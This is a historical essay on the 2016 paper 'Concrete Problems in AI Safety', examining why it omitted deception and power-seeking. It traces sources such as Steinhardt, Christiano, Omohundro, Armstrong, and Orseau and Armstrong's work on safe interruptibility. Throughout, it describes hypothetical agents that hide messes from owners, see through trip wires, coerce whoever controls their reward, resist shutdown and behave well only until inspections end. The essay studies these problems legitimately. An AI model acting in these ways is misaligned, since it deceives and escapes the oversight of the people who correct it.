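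Dietterich and Horvitz considered five near-term problems more important: bugs, cyberattacks, badly specified instructions, handovers of control between people and machines, and economic disruption. They named the problem of instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour. Many stories about out-of-control superintelligence, they wrote, were versions of this problem. They connected the extreme scenarios with an ordinary engineering problem, in print and for a mainstream audience, eight months before "Concrete Problems" appeared.

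The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, the two leading meetings in machine learning, and 352 (21 per cent) answered. When asked how much society should prioritise research on minimising the risks of AI, 48 per cent said more than it currently did and 12 per cent said less.

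Grace and her colleagues also showed respondents Russell's 2014 argument, including his claim about self-preservation and resources. Seventy per cent said the problem it described was at least moderately important, and 11 per cent said the problem wasn't real. But 63 per cent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The passage also covered badly specified goals, so some respondents may have been agreeing with that part alone. People already interested in the future of AI may also have been more likely to reply.

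These answers suggest that Ng and Etzioni were more dismissive than the typical researcher, although many researchers shared Ng's doubt about working on the problem at that time. But "Concrete Problems" came out in June 2016, before the results were published in 2017, so its authors had only public remarks and private conversations to judge by. The audience explanation depends on how the authors expected colleagues to react, so it could be true even if they overestimated the hostility.

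### What the field discouraged

In an interview that Conn published, Amodei told Baum that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on the unintended behaviour of AI systems. Baum suspected that indifference was the larger obstacle. When he was an engineer and raised the social effects of their research with his colleagues, they told him, in effect, that it was nice and he should get back to work. The field was not discouraging concern about safety, so fear of seeming concerned cannot explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out deception and power-seeking.

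Researchers who talked about superintelligence risked losing their colleagues' respect, as the Mars comparison and the remark about Trump show. The risk probably depended on who was talking. Two presidents of AAAI could recommend studying superintelligence without endangering their careers, especially since they gave more weight to near-term problems. Researchers with less standing had more to lose, and could not count on the same patience if they devoted a fifth of their agenda to machines that mislead their makers.

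Ng and many of the surveyed researchers objected that there was no useful work to do yet. An author could answer this objection by proposing an experiment, and Etzioni praised "Concrete Problems" when it came out. But an author with a purely scientific motive would also have left out subjects on which nobody could make progress.

A section on power-seeking would also have been harder to justify than one on reward hacking, which requires only a badly written reward. Etzioni and the AI100 panel doubted that AI systems would have long-term aims of their own any time soon, so the section would have had to defend that premise to readers who had good reasons to reject it.

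## 2014 to 2016: what Steinhardt and Christiano wrote for other readers

Before June 2016, Steinhardt and Christiano had each written about the risks of AI without having to satisfy co-authors. Amodei and colleagues wrote that these informal pieces, an essay by Steinhardt and a blog by Christiano called *AI Control*, had inspired parts of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If both men discussed deception and power-seeking in their own writing, the joint paper may have left these subjects out because it was meant for different readers. Fear of mainstream readers is a poor explanation for leaving out a subject that was also missing from their own writing.

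*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) may have had much the same readers as "Concrete Problems". Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, wrote it mainly for "other researchers" and hoped they would publish their own views too. Christiano's blog is the better test of whether the audience affected which topics were included, since its readers probably already took the problem seriously.

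### Ordinary and extraordinary engineering

Steinhardt published his essay on 24 June 2015, almost exactly a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He defined AI as technology that carries out tasks with little or no human guidance, advanced AI as AI that handles much more complex and general tasks than any system of the time, and highly capable AI as AI that outperforms people in all or almost all domains. He was therefore asking researchers to think about something very like Bostrom's superintelligence. That same year, Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

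Steinhardt asked whether AI deserved as much care as engineers give to bridges, and whether it also needed precautions that engineers would not normally take. He thought machine learning fell short of even the ordinary engineering standard. Engineers could not easily tell how a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters had reached a prediction, or divide the model into parts to check separately. Models could also fail when the data changed. He cited an experiment in which a program that picked out names in text was 92 per cent accurate on one dataset and 58 per cent accurate on another that looked similar. He expected few of his colleagues to dispute any of this.

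Steinhardt was more tentative about the extra precautions but still favored them. He considered only risks that could seriously affect a large fraction of the world's population. He thought each was unlikely but not implausible, and argued that the total risk could still be large. For example, five independent risks of 3 per cent each give a 14 per cent chance that at least one happens. His list included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, and systems so opaque that people could no longer understand or intervene in them.

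Steinhardt called the remaining risk mis-optimization. In this scenario, an AI system would "acquire a large amount of power", use it for too narrow a goal and harm people as a result. He thought this could happen because it is easier to improve a system's abilities than its values. A robot that is wrong about where the stairs are will find out when it falls down them, but a robot that has learned to care only about speed won't necessarily encounter any evidence that this is the wrong goal.

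Steinhardt listed Omohundro's drives among arguments similar to his own, along with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI system could easily gain power even if it started with few resources. He disagreed with the strongest form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but thought the difficulty of teaching values often led to similar conclusions. So at least one of the six authors knew Omohundro's argument a year before they published "Concrete Problems", which doesn't cite it. Christiano had very probably come across it too, since Steinhardt thanked him for comments on a draft of the essay.

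### Power without deception

Steinhardt warned that people might become unable to intervene in very complex systems, and that an AI system's abilities might change too quickly for trial and error. In both cases, people could lose control even if the system hid nothing. He wrote nothing about systems that mislead their operators or resist correction.

The 2016 paper went further on deception than the essay, since it briefly considered an agent that sees through a test and avoids getting caught. So the six authors can't have toned down what Steinhardt had been saying about deception. He might have left the subject out because he feared it would put off the same readers, but that would be odd when he was telling them that humanity might lose control over its future.

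The essay also throws some light on why power-seeking was not one of the paper's five problems. Steinhardt proposed five directions for research:

- Algorithms that learn values, so that programmers don't have to write them by hand.
- Learning from weak evidence, because people often act against their own values or are wrong about what they are.
- Formal statements of how a system should behave, with proofs that it does.
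- Transparency, or ways to see how a system reaches its decisions.
- Study of the likely effects of AI, including thought experiments about how advanced systems might behave.

None of these is specifically about stopping a system from acquiring power. Steinhardt's main remedy for mis-optimization was to give the system better values, and a system with the right values would presumably use its power well. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a list of research problems, so it is most fairly compared with this list, which also omits power-seeking. The paper left out the essay's explanation of why the research mattered, which included the warning about an AI system that gains power.

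Transparency is a useful check on this reasoning, because seeing how a system makes decisions would also help people catch it deceiving them. Amodei and colleagues moved transparency from the main problems to a list of related ones. They can hardly have thought it disreputable, since Olah worked on ways to see what neural networks had learned and the paper cited his work. The paper evidently left out some subjects for reasons unrelated to stigma.

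### Christiano on resources and influence

Christiano wrote about AI systems gaining power in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*. The post is undated, but it follows up one that Steinhardt cited in June 2015, so Christiano probably wrote it before the paper. It concerns episodic reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes a series of separate attempts, receives a reward after each, and learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible.

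Christiano judged such a system by its regret, the gap between the total reward it earns and the total that some fixed way of behaving would have earned. A system was human-level if it did almost as well as a particular person would have. He thought a good RL system could probably be effective at "acquiring resources and expanding its influence", but that nobody knew how to build an equally effective one that would use them as its owners wanted. If powerful systems of this kind became widely available without progress on that problem, he expected this to be bad for humanity.

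This is a weaker claim than Omohundro's, because Christiano didn't try to show that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. He assumed a competent system would be good at getting resources and influence, and worried about what it would do with them. He also thought there was probably good reason to hope that people would learn to build useful AI before they learned to build dangerous RL systems, or at the same time.

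### How a hidden mess replaced a deceived user

The clearest link between the blog and the paper is Christiano's essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their discussion of the method "draws heavily" on the essay. In semi-supervised RL, the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts but is scored on all of them.

Suppose a robot cleans 100 offices and the owner carefully inspects 10 of them. For the other 90, the robot has to estimate how an inspection would have gone, using easily observed evidence such as whether the owner looks pleased. If the owner's smile were the reward, the robot could earn it by hiding dirt under the rug. In semi-supervised RL, the smile is only evidence about the real reward, so hiding the dirt earns the robot nothing and makes the smile useless as evidence.

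In Christiano's essay, the agent deceived its user. Amodei and colleagues used the same reasoning but had the robot hide a mess under the rug. This fits the explanation that they changed the vocabulary and kept the idea. But they used a cleaning robot to illustrate all five problems, so they had reason to change the example even if they had no objection to the word "deceive."

The method works only if the careful inspections find the hidden dirt. Amodei and colleagues assumed they would, describing the measure of success as "reliable but sparse". On 28 May 2016, 24 days before the paper appeared, Christiano posted *Learning with catastrophes*, which considers what happens when this assumption fails.

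He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian at 65 miles per hour in a residential area. During training, a judge looks at records of what the agent observed and did, and marks the catastrophic ones. Once deployed, the agent has no time to consult the judge, so it must already have learned to avoid anything the judge would mark.

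Ideally, the designers would test the agent in every possible environment and penalise each catastrophe until none occurred. Since this would take far too long, Christiano suggested training an adversary, a second AI system that controls the environment and earns a reward whenever it gets the agent to cause a catastrophe. The designers would deploy the agent only after the adversary had failed a set number of times in a row. He thought this approach had serious problems and would not work on its own.

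A person could judge a weak system, but Christiano pointed out that a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that "look inoffensive to a human judge". He wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI that was more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need a solution to what he called the informed oversight problem, roughly how to make sure a judge understands an action well enough to evaluate it.

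This is close to deception, though an action can look harmless without anyone disguising it. Christiano did not discuss an agent that could tell the adversary's tests from real work and misbehave only in real work, as in a treacherous turn. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept part of his idea, suggesting that a second agent check the first one's rewards and noting that the checker would have to be more powerful.

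Another agenda from the same year, which Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote for MIRI about advanced machine-learning systems, had separate headings for informed oversight and "averting instrumental incentives", a technical name for preventing power-seeking. Taylor is named in the acknowledgements of "Concrete Problems", so researchers close to its authors could already describe both subjects as problems in machine learning, although this doesn't mean they could have tested them on the systems of 2016.

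### What reached the paper

| Idea | Earlier source | Treatment in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail when the data change | Steinhardt | Kept as one of the five problems |
| Learning from a few careful evaluations | Christiano | Kept as the main proposal for scalable oversight |
| An agent deceives its user | Christiano | Reworded as a robot hiding a mess |
| A judge must be more capable than the system it judges | Christiano | Reduced to a remark about reward hacking |
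| A narrow goal causes wider harm | Steinhardt | Kept under side effects, without the system gaining great power |
| AI systems gain resources and influence | Steinhardt, Christiano | Reworded as a proposal to penalise influence, to prevent side effects |
| Almost any goal leads to the same drives | Steinhardt, citing Omohundro | Dropped |
| People lose control over their future | Steinhardt | Dropped, apart from a remark that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge |
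| Seeing how a system makes decisions | Steinhardt | Moved to related problems |
| Cyberattacks and unemployment | Steinhardt | Moved to related problems, under abuse and policy |

The audience explanation fits power-seeking better than deception. Steinhardt and Christiano had both written about AI systems gaining power, and "Concrete Problems" discussed it only as something to limit to prevent side effects. But Steinhardt had raised it with machine-learning researchers under his own name as a student, so he either didn't expect to lose their respect or thought it was worth the risk. He might still have been more careful in a paper that also carried the names of three Google researchers.

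"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differed from Steinhardt's and Christiano's earlier writing in its authors as well as its readers. Amodei and Olah were listed first, as equal contributors, so Steinhardt and Christiano probably didn't have the final say. A paper with six authors tends to contain what all six are willing to defend. If one of the other four doubted that AI systems would seek power, the group could have dropped the subject for that reason, without considering readers. Comparing the paper with the earlier writing can't show whether the change in authors or the change in readers explains the omission.

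Steinhardt and Christiano also asked for concreteness when they were writing for readers other than sceptics. Christiano called on his own blog for "relevant empirical research, today", and Steinhardt wanted research that people could make progress on immediately. This makes it less likely that they adopted the preference to please sceptics. But neither of them treated experiments as a condition for discussing a subject. Steinhardt recommended thought experiments, and less than four weeks before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, Christiano described practical algorithms for avoiding catastrophes as an open problem.

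"Concrete Problems" added the stricter requirement that a problem be ready for experiments now. This may have come from Amodei, who expressed the same preference in his interview with Baum two months later. But that interview was also public, so it can't show whether he would have asked for the same thing in private.

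## June 2016: what the paper includes, renames and omits

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues set extreme scenarios aside without rejecting them. They wrote that most public discussion of AI accidents had been about such scenarios, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They objected only that such discussion could be imprecise, and cited Davis and Lawrence on this point. They did not say whether a superintelligent agent with a bad goal was likely, and they expected their own five problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable.

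People who feared superintelligence and people who thought it was a fantasy could both have signed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." That would have helped its six authors whether they disagreed with each other or agreed and wanted to win over their colleagues.

### The "Futurist Community"

Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues grouped other work on AI safety by community. They began with engineers who formally verify systems such as aircraft collision avoidance. The heading "Futurist Community" covered Bostrom's book, a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and not much concerned with modern machine learning. They thought their own empirical approach would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

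The word "futurist" doesn't fit some of this work well. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, presented at an AAAI conference workshop, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that learn their values from people. He argued that an agent's current values can conflict with the values it is about to learn, which gives it a motive to manipulate how people choose the new ones. This is a technical argument about an agent interfering with its own correction. Amodei and colleagues grouped the paper with three other works and described them all as research on how future AI systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences.

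"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put the futurists under a separate heading, but it drew fairly freely on their ideas and credited them. It cited an informal essay by Armstrong in its discussion of side effects and two papers by Dewey in its discussion of reward hacking. It also acknowledged that MIRI had studied several of the same issues.

### Robots that hide things

Deception appears in the paper as a kind of reward hacking. If designers reward a cleaning robot for an office free of messes, Amodei and colleagues wrote, it might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so they can't tell it about new types of mess. Disabling its vision affects only what the robot perceives, but covering a mess could also fool an owner who walks in. In another example, designers reward the robot for using bleach, and it pours the bleach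 down the drain to "give the appearance of success".

An owner who saw the covered mess or the empty bleach bottles would form a false belief about the office, so these are cases of deception in a broad sense. But the robot could do this without any idea of what its owner believes. It might cover a mess by accident, receive the reward and learn to do it again. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar distinction about published cases of systems gaming their objectives, such as a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. None of those systems had a model of the person overseeing it.

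Amodei and colleagues did briefly consider an agent that takes its overseers into account. They proposed trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system and monitor. An agent with the right values would not exploit the weakness, so the designers immediately stop any agent that does. For a cleaning robot, the trip wire might be a switch that marks every room as clean. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire and intentionally avoid it, while still causing harm in less obvious ways. To do this, the robot would have to recognise the switch as a trap and predict what its owner would do if the robot touched it.

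"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to Bostrom's treacherous turn where it mentions that an agent could see through a trip wire. The EA Forum's entry on capability control lists tripwires among the methods Bostrom described in his book, so in this case the paper kept both the idea and the name. It suggested no experiment on agents that see through trip wires.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more optimistic in its section on scalable oversight. It claims that rare but reliable evaluations "may incentivize communication and transparency by the agent". It also sketches a test in which an agent learns to play an Atari game mostly from the score on the screen and can change the displayed score without changing the real one. If it did, anyone watching the screen would be wrong about how well it was playing. This is about the simplest possible experiment on deception, and researchers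 could have run it in 2016.

Amodei and colleagues also proposed "goal transparency", which meant training an agent so that an observer could easily infer its goal from its actions. The actions would be treated as an encoding of the agent's reward function, and training would favour actions that could be decoded accurately. This is a natural defence against hidden aims, but they offered it as a defence against side effects, arguing that a robot that knocks over furniture on its way to a coffee cup makes its purpose harder to infer.

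### A person in the reward loop

An agent with a wide enough range of actions could wirehead by tampering with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about systems in which a person helps determine the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to "coerce or harm" that person. For example, if an owner rewards a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever the office looks clean, a strong enough robot could get the reward by holding his finger on the button instead of cleaning.

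This sentence is the most alarming passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper then proposes an experiment with no person in it. The experiment uses a delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. The idea comes from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which is about idealised agents that no computer could run.

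Ring and Orseau showed when a reward-seeking agent would use the box. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest work earns 0.5 on average if the box exists, and that the agent assigns probability P to the box existing. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, since the box would give the maximum reward of 1. Honest work is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect score if there is no box. Trying the box is worth more once P is above two thirds, so the agent will certainly try to use it by then.

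Ring and Orseau then supposed that the environment could also alter the agent's code. Once the agent has set its reward to the maximum of 1, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. In one of their two main results, they argued that, for a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Amodei and colleagues used the box but didn't mention survival. A practical paper could reasonably skip a result about agents that nobody could build, but the box came from the same idealised setting. Amodei and colleagues probably knew the result, since they thanked Orseau for detailed feedback.

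"Concrete Problems" made a similar choice when it proposed model lookahead, in which an agent that plans ahead could receive reward for the future states it expects as well as for the present one. Designers cannot use reward to influence an agent that has already replaced its reward function, but they can penalise it beforehand for planning the replacement. For related ideas, the paper cited Everitt, Filan and colleagues' *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), whose abstract summarises Omohundro's argument about goal preservation. A reader could therefore find that argument by following one reference.

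Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and looked for cases where it fails. In one of their examples, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. They concluded that such opportunities are harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent predicts that it would win fewer games after the change, so it doesn't use the bug.

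The same agent would also have a reason to stop its designers from changing its utility function, since it would judge their change in the same way. This drive to protect one's goals, which Omohundro described, could be a side effect of model lookahead, but Amodei and colleagues mentioned only the technique's benefit.

"Concrete Problems" mentions manipulation of people once more, under "variable indifference", the goal of having an agent optimise some things in its surroundings without trying to optimise others. For example, the agent might maximise reward without altering the reward function or "trying to manipulate human behavior". "Concrete Problems" suggests routing the optimisation around parts of the environment and says that a true solution would have applications throughout safety.

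*Concrete Problems* names no source for this, but the idea resembles a proposal in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which the paper lists with the work of the futurists. Armstrong began with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint that it was turning on humanity. He observed that this wouldn't make the AI behave, because it could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He therefore imagined making the AI indifferent to the explosion. *Human Control* (2023) describes a version from 2016 in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether people give one.

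If Armstrong's proposal was the source, variable indifference is the best example in the paper of an old idea under a new name. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out the bomb and describes a general technique instead. It still openly discusses an agent manipulating people, so the change makes the danger sound less dramatic without concealing it.

### Power under the name of influence

Amodei and colleagues discussed power as a cause of side effects, in a proposal called "Penalize Influence". They preferred that an agent avoid positions where it could easily do damage, "even though that might be convenient". For example, their cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water among delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to mop there. The word "convenient" expresses a small part of Omohundro's argument, because the robot gains the ability to do damage only as a means of getting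 its work done.

A designer who wants to penalise an agent's influence has to measure it first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested empowerment as a measure, which is the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and its future state. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do. In a deterministic world, according to a formula quoted in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach and observe.

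"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives three examples: an agent locked in a small room, a button that cuts power to a million houses, and a person who writes down everything the agent does. The figures below for the rooms and the note-taker are only illustrative, as is the lamp.

| Situation | Outcomes the agent can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Locked in a room with 4 places to stand | 4 | 2 bits |
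| Has a key and can reach 64 places | 64 | 6 bits |
| Can turn off one lamp | 2 | 1 bit |
| Can cut power to a million houses | 2 | 1 bit |
| Somebody writes down 10 moves, each one of 4 kinds | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

Suppose a designer deducts one point of reward for every bit. The key adds 4 bits, so the robot will take it only if it is worth more than 4 points, as the designer wanted. But the robot loses no more points for controlling the power supply of a million houses than for controlling a lamp, and it loses 20 points for walking past somebody with a notebook.

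Amodei and colleagues pointed out this flaw. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how large its impact is. Penalising empowerment could also lead the robot to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. Later work found related problems. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a simple world where an agent's empowerment depends on whether it is measured over an even or an odd number of steps. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved that an AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment may prefer to give the person broad control over things that have no bearing on any of their goals.

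*Concrete Problems* cited *Empowerment*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), for the concept of empowerment. Their argument is close to Omohundro's. They began by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, just as they would rather be rich than poor or free than imprisoned, because it is good to keep one's options open. An agent has zero empowerment when its actions have no effect that it can perceive. Salge and colleagues considered this equivalent to death, so maximising empowerment gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion".

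The researchers who introduced empowerment proposed it as a motive that designers could give an agent or that evolution might have approximated in animals. Omohundro argued that even an agent built only to play chess would seek influence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" observes that agents that maximise empowerment put themselves in positions of great influence, and proposes penalising empowerment instead of rewarding it. It doesn't claim that agents with other goals would also tend to seek influence.

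### Shutdown in a parenthesis

Amodei and colleagues discussed how an agent might learn to avoid harming other people's interests, and mentioned methods that could stop it from blocking a person who wants to shut it down. In a parenthesis, they called shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right" and cited another paper on it. They proposed no experiment on shutdown and gave no example of it with the cleaning robot.

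A lack of suitable experiments does not explain this well. In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced simple environments for testing eight safety properties. Four of them correspond to problems in the 2016 paper: side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. The others include safe interruptibility (whether people can interrupt an agent without it learning to resist) and absent supervisor (whether an agent behaves the same when nobody is watching). Three of the eight *Gridworlds* authors, Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had given detailed feedback on "Concrete Problems".

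These environments are small grids that did not require more capable AI systems to build, so Amodei and colleagues could probably have proposed something similar. But they might have doubted that studying an agent moving around a grid would reveal much about a system that understood what an off switch was.

### What the cleaning robot never does

Amodei and colleagues never claimed that agents with very different goals will all seek power. Their example of the robot with the bucket involves only one robot. Illustrating the general claim would take several robots with different jobs, such as cleaning, delivering post and watering plants. Each would copy the master key, take over the best charging point and cover its off switch, although nobody had rewarded it for this. A designer who corrected the cleaning robot's reward to stop this behaviour would then find it in the robot that delivers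 post.

The cleaning robot also never behaves well in order to escape correction. A robot that did so might prefer to sweep dirt into the stairwell, which is quicker, but know that the owner will inspect every office for a month and retrain any robot that does this. It would clean properly for that month and start using the stairwell the day after the last inspection. The paper's robot that hides a mess gets its reward immediately, whereas this one gives up an advantage now so that nobody will change it. The paper's agent that sees through a trip wire is more similar, since it has recognised a test, but it does other harm while it avoids the trap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't describe an agent that waits until the tests are over before it misbehaves.

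The paper also omits the case of a robot whose aim differs from its reward. The harmful aims it describes come from a mistake in the reward, such as rewarding the robot for using bleach or for not seeing messes. But even with a correct reward, given only when an office is clean, a robot could learn a different aim. If every clean office in training smelled of lemon, the robot might learn to pursue the smell. In an office with unscented cleaning products, it would then spray lemon oil over the dirt.

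Amodei and colleagues had a category for failures under a correct objective, but they limited it to systems that would behave correctly if they had perfect beliefs. The lemon robot doesn't belong in that category, because it may know that the office is dirty. If it also knew that its owner wanted clean offices, and cleaned them only until the inspections ended, it would be deceptively aligned.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to distinguishing a wrong aim from a wrong reward in a footnote about hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one agent delegates tasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing the tasks. The sub-agents might not serve the real goals of the agent above them, just as that agent might not serve the goals of the people who built it. The paper calls this "an intriguing analogy". But the footnote doesn't separate the two problems, because a sub-agent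 could go wrong in this way merely because its reward was a poor match for the task.

### How the explanations fit the text

Amodei and colleagues generally included a danger when they could derive it from an ordinary design mistake. For example, an agent has an incentive to coerce a person who controls its reward, and a robot rewarded only for cleaning may carry a bucket of water among electronics. They left out claims about what intelligent agents in general will do. This choice would make sense if they saw deception and power-seeking as consequences of the five problems, but also if they wanted every step to be acceptable to a sceptical colleague.

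A change of vocabulary explains only part of the omission. It fits the passages on variable indifference and the mess under the rug, and perhaps the use of "influence". But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" keeps "wireheading" and "trip wires", both familiar to the people it calls futurists, and it never makes the general argument for power-seeking under any name.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that there was less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking than on safe exploration and distributional shift, and calls its treatment of the first two exploratory. This also counts against the idea that the paper's problems were mainly well-established ones. A topic did not need a finished method to be included, since the paper presents the empowerment penalty and then lists its faults.

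Undeveloped theory is a good explanation for why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" omits the lemon robot, since the paper's division of accidents has no place for it. But it doesn't explain well why the paper omits the argument about self-protection, which was already in the works the paper cites. Those works describe reward-seeking agents that turn into survival agents, intelligent systems that protect their goals, and an AI that seizes the detonator meant to keep it in check.

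"Concrete Problems" includes a sentence about coercing or harming people. Readers could easily miss it, but authors determined to remove everything alarming would surely have cut it first. In 2017 The Morning Paper, a blog that summarises computer-science research, praised the paper for its lack of sensationalism and called it "very grounded and pragmatic". The blog's summary covered trip wires and the button worth one bit, but not coercion, shutdown or the agent that sees through the trap. This is only one reader's response, but it suggests that a paper could mention such things briefly and still seem sober.

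The general claim about power-seeking would have been harder to include without drawing attention, because it needs a defence, and people could sincerely doubt it. *The Veto Variable* describes the claim as proven for optimal policies, argued analytically for learned goals, and measured only in small grid environments. The proof dates from 2019, so in June 2016 "Concrete Problems" would have had to rely on Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments. Its authors could have left those out because they expected colleagues to object or because they had objections of their own.

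## 2015 to 2016: papers for the same readers that discussed shutdown avoidance and instrumental goals

Two research agendas and three technical papers from 2015 and 2016 discuss shutdown avoidance or other instrumental goals, and mainstream AI venues published three of the five. If machine-learning researchers would not tolerate talk of power-seeking or deception, papers on these subjects should have failed or appeared only where those researchers wouldn't see them.

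### Two agendas that named the problem

AAAI published the drive arguments in its own magazine half a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. They appeared in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described the research that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for. In a section on control, they wrote that if a system selects the actions that best allow it to complete a task, then avoiding conditions that would stop it from pursuing the task is "a natural subgoal". Such a system would therefore avoid being deactivated, repurposed or significantly altered. They cited Omohundro and Bostrom for this and for the claim that acquiring resources is another natural subgoal.

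Russell and his co-authors wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction or shutdown, and thought it looked tractable. They also suggested studying whether a system that cares little about the distant future would gather fewer resources, and proposed "experimental investigation of simple systems that display these subgoals". Their proposal counts against the explanation that nobody could design an experiment on power-seeking in 2016, although they didn't say what the experiment would be.

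The article's acknowledgements thank Dietterich, Horvitz and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for feedback. Russell and colleagues also reported that people had called their agenda and its concerns "anti-AI", a description they vigorously contested. So the subject drew criticism even in an article that also covered unemployment, privacy and self-driving cars.

MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) went further and made "averting instrumental incentives" one of its eight problems. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk about this agenda, Taylor gave the example of a sandwich-making robot that might raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent by making people less likely to switch it off. She suggested looking for what such strategies have in common and designing systems that have no incentive to use them.

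Taylor admitted that this seemed difficult and was "very underspecified". She described "Concrete Problems" as more empirical, because it focused on problems that researchers could study with existing methods. A list chosen that way could easily leave out a problem that even its proponents didn't know how to specify. MIRI published the agenda itself, so no outside editor or referee had to accept it, and its existence is weak evidence of what mainstream researchers would have tolerated.

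### Interruption as a flaw in a learning algorithm

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, is a better test because it passed peer review at a machine-learning conference. It examines whether a robot that learns by trial and error would learn to avoid its off switch. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper on 6 May 2016, more than six weeks before "Concrete Problems" appeared. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI.

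In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one job, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody wanted this, because carrying boxes is still the more important job.

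Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of the learning rule. After each step, the robot revises its estimate of what that step was worth, using an estimate of what comes next:

- Sarsa, a standard algorithm, uses the action that the robot actually takes next. When that action is a forced shutdown half the time, the estimate for going outside settles at 0.5, and the robot stays in.
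- Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the best action available next, whatever the robot actually does. The estimate for going outside stays at 1, and the robot keeps going out.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safe if its update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. A robot that people always interrupt in the same place may never learn what reward it could have received there, so the proofs require it to sometimes ignore the interruption button early in training. For a more general agent, the paper proved that one sufficient schedule sets the chance of ignoring the button at 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. With natural logarithms, the chance is about 7 per cent after a million steps.

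Orseau and Armstrong cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the concern that a "superintelligent" agent might resist shutdown, and kept the word in quotation marks. As a counter-example, they described an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and proved that designers could make even this agent safely interruptible. But they also proved a result that supports Omohundro. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.9 at every step in one place, or 1 at every step in another place where people may interrupt it, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the higher-reward option is worth 2 and the other 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the higher-reward option is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account avoids the place where they happen.

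Specialists received "Safely Interruptible Agents" well. In an announcement dated 1 June 2016, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"*, MIRI welcomed "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility". Researchers later extended the definition of safe interruptibility to groups of agents in a paper at NIPS. The work also got more press attention than its authors probably wanted. Newspapers called it Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. This was misleading, because installing a button is easy and the paper was about what the agent learns when the button is pressed.

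### Why an uncertain robot defers

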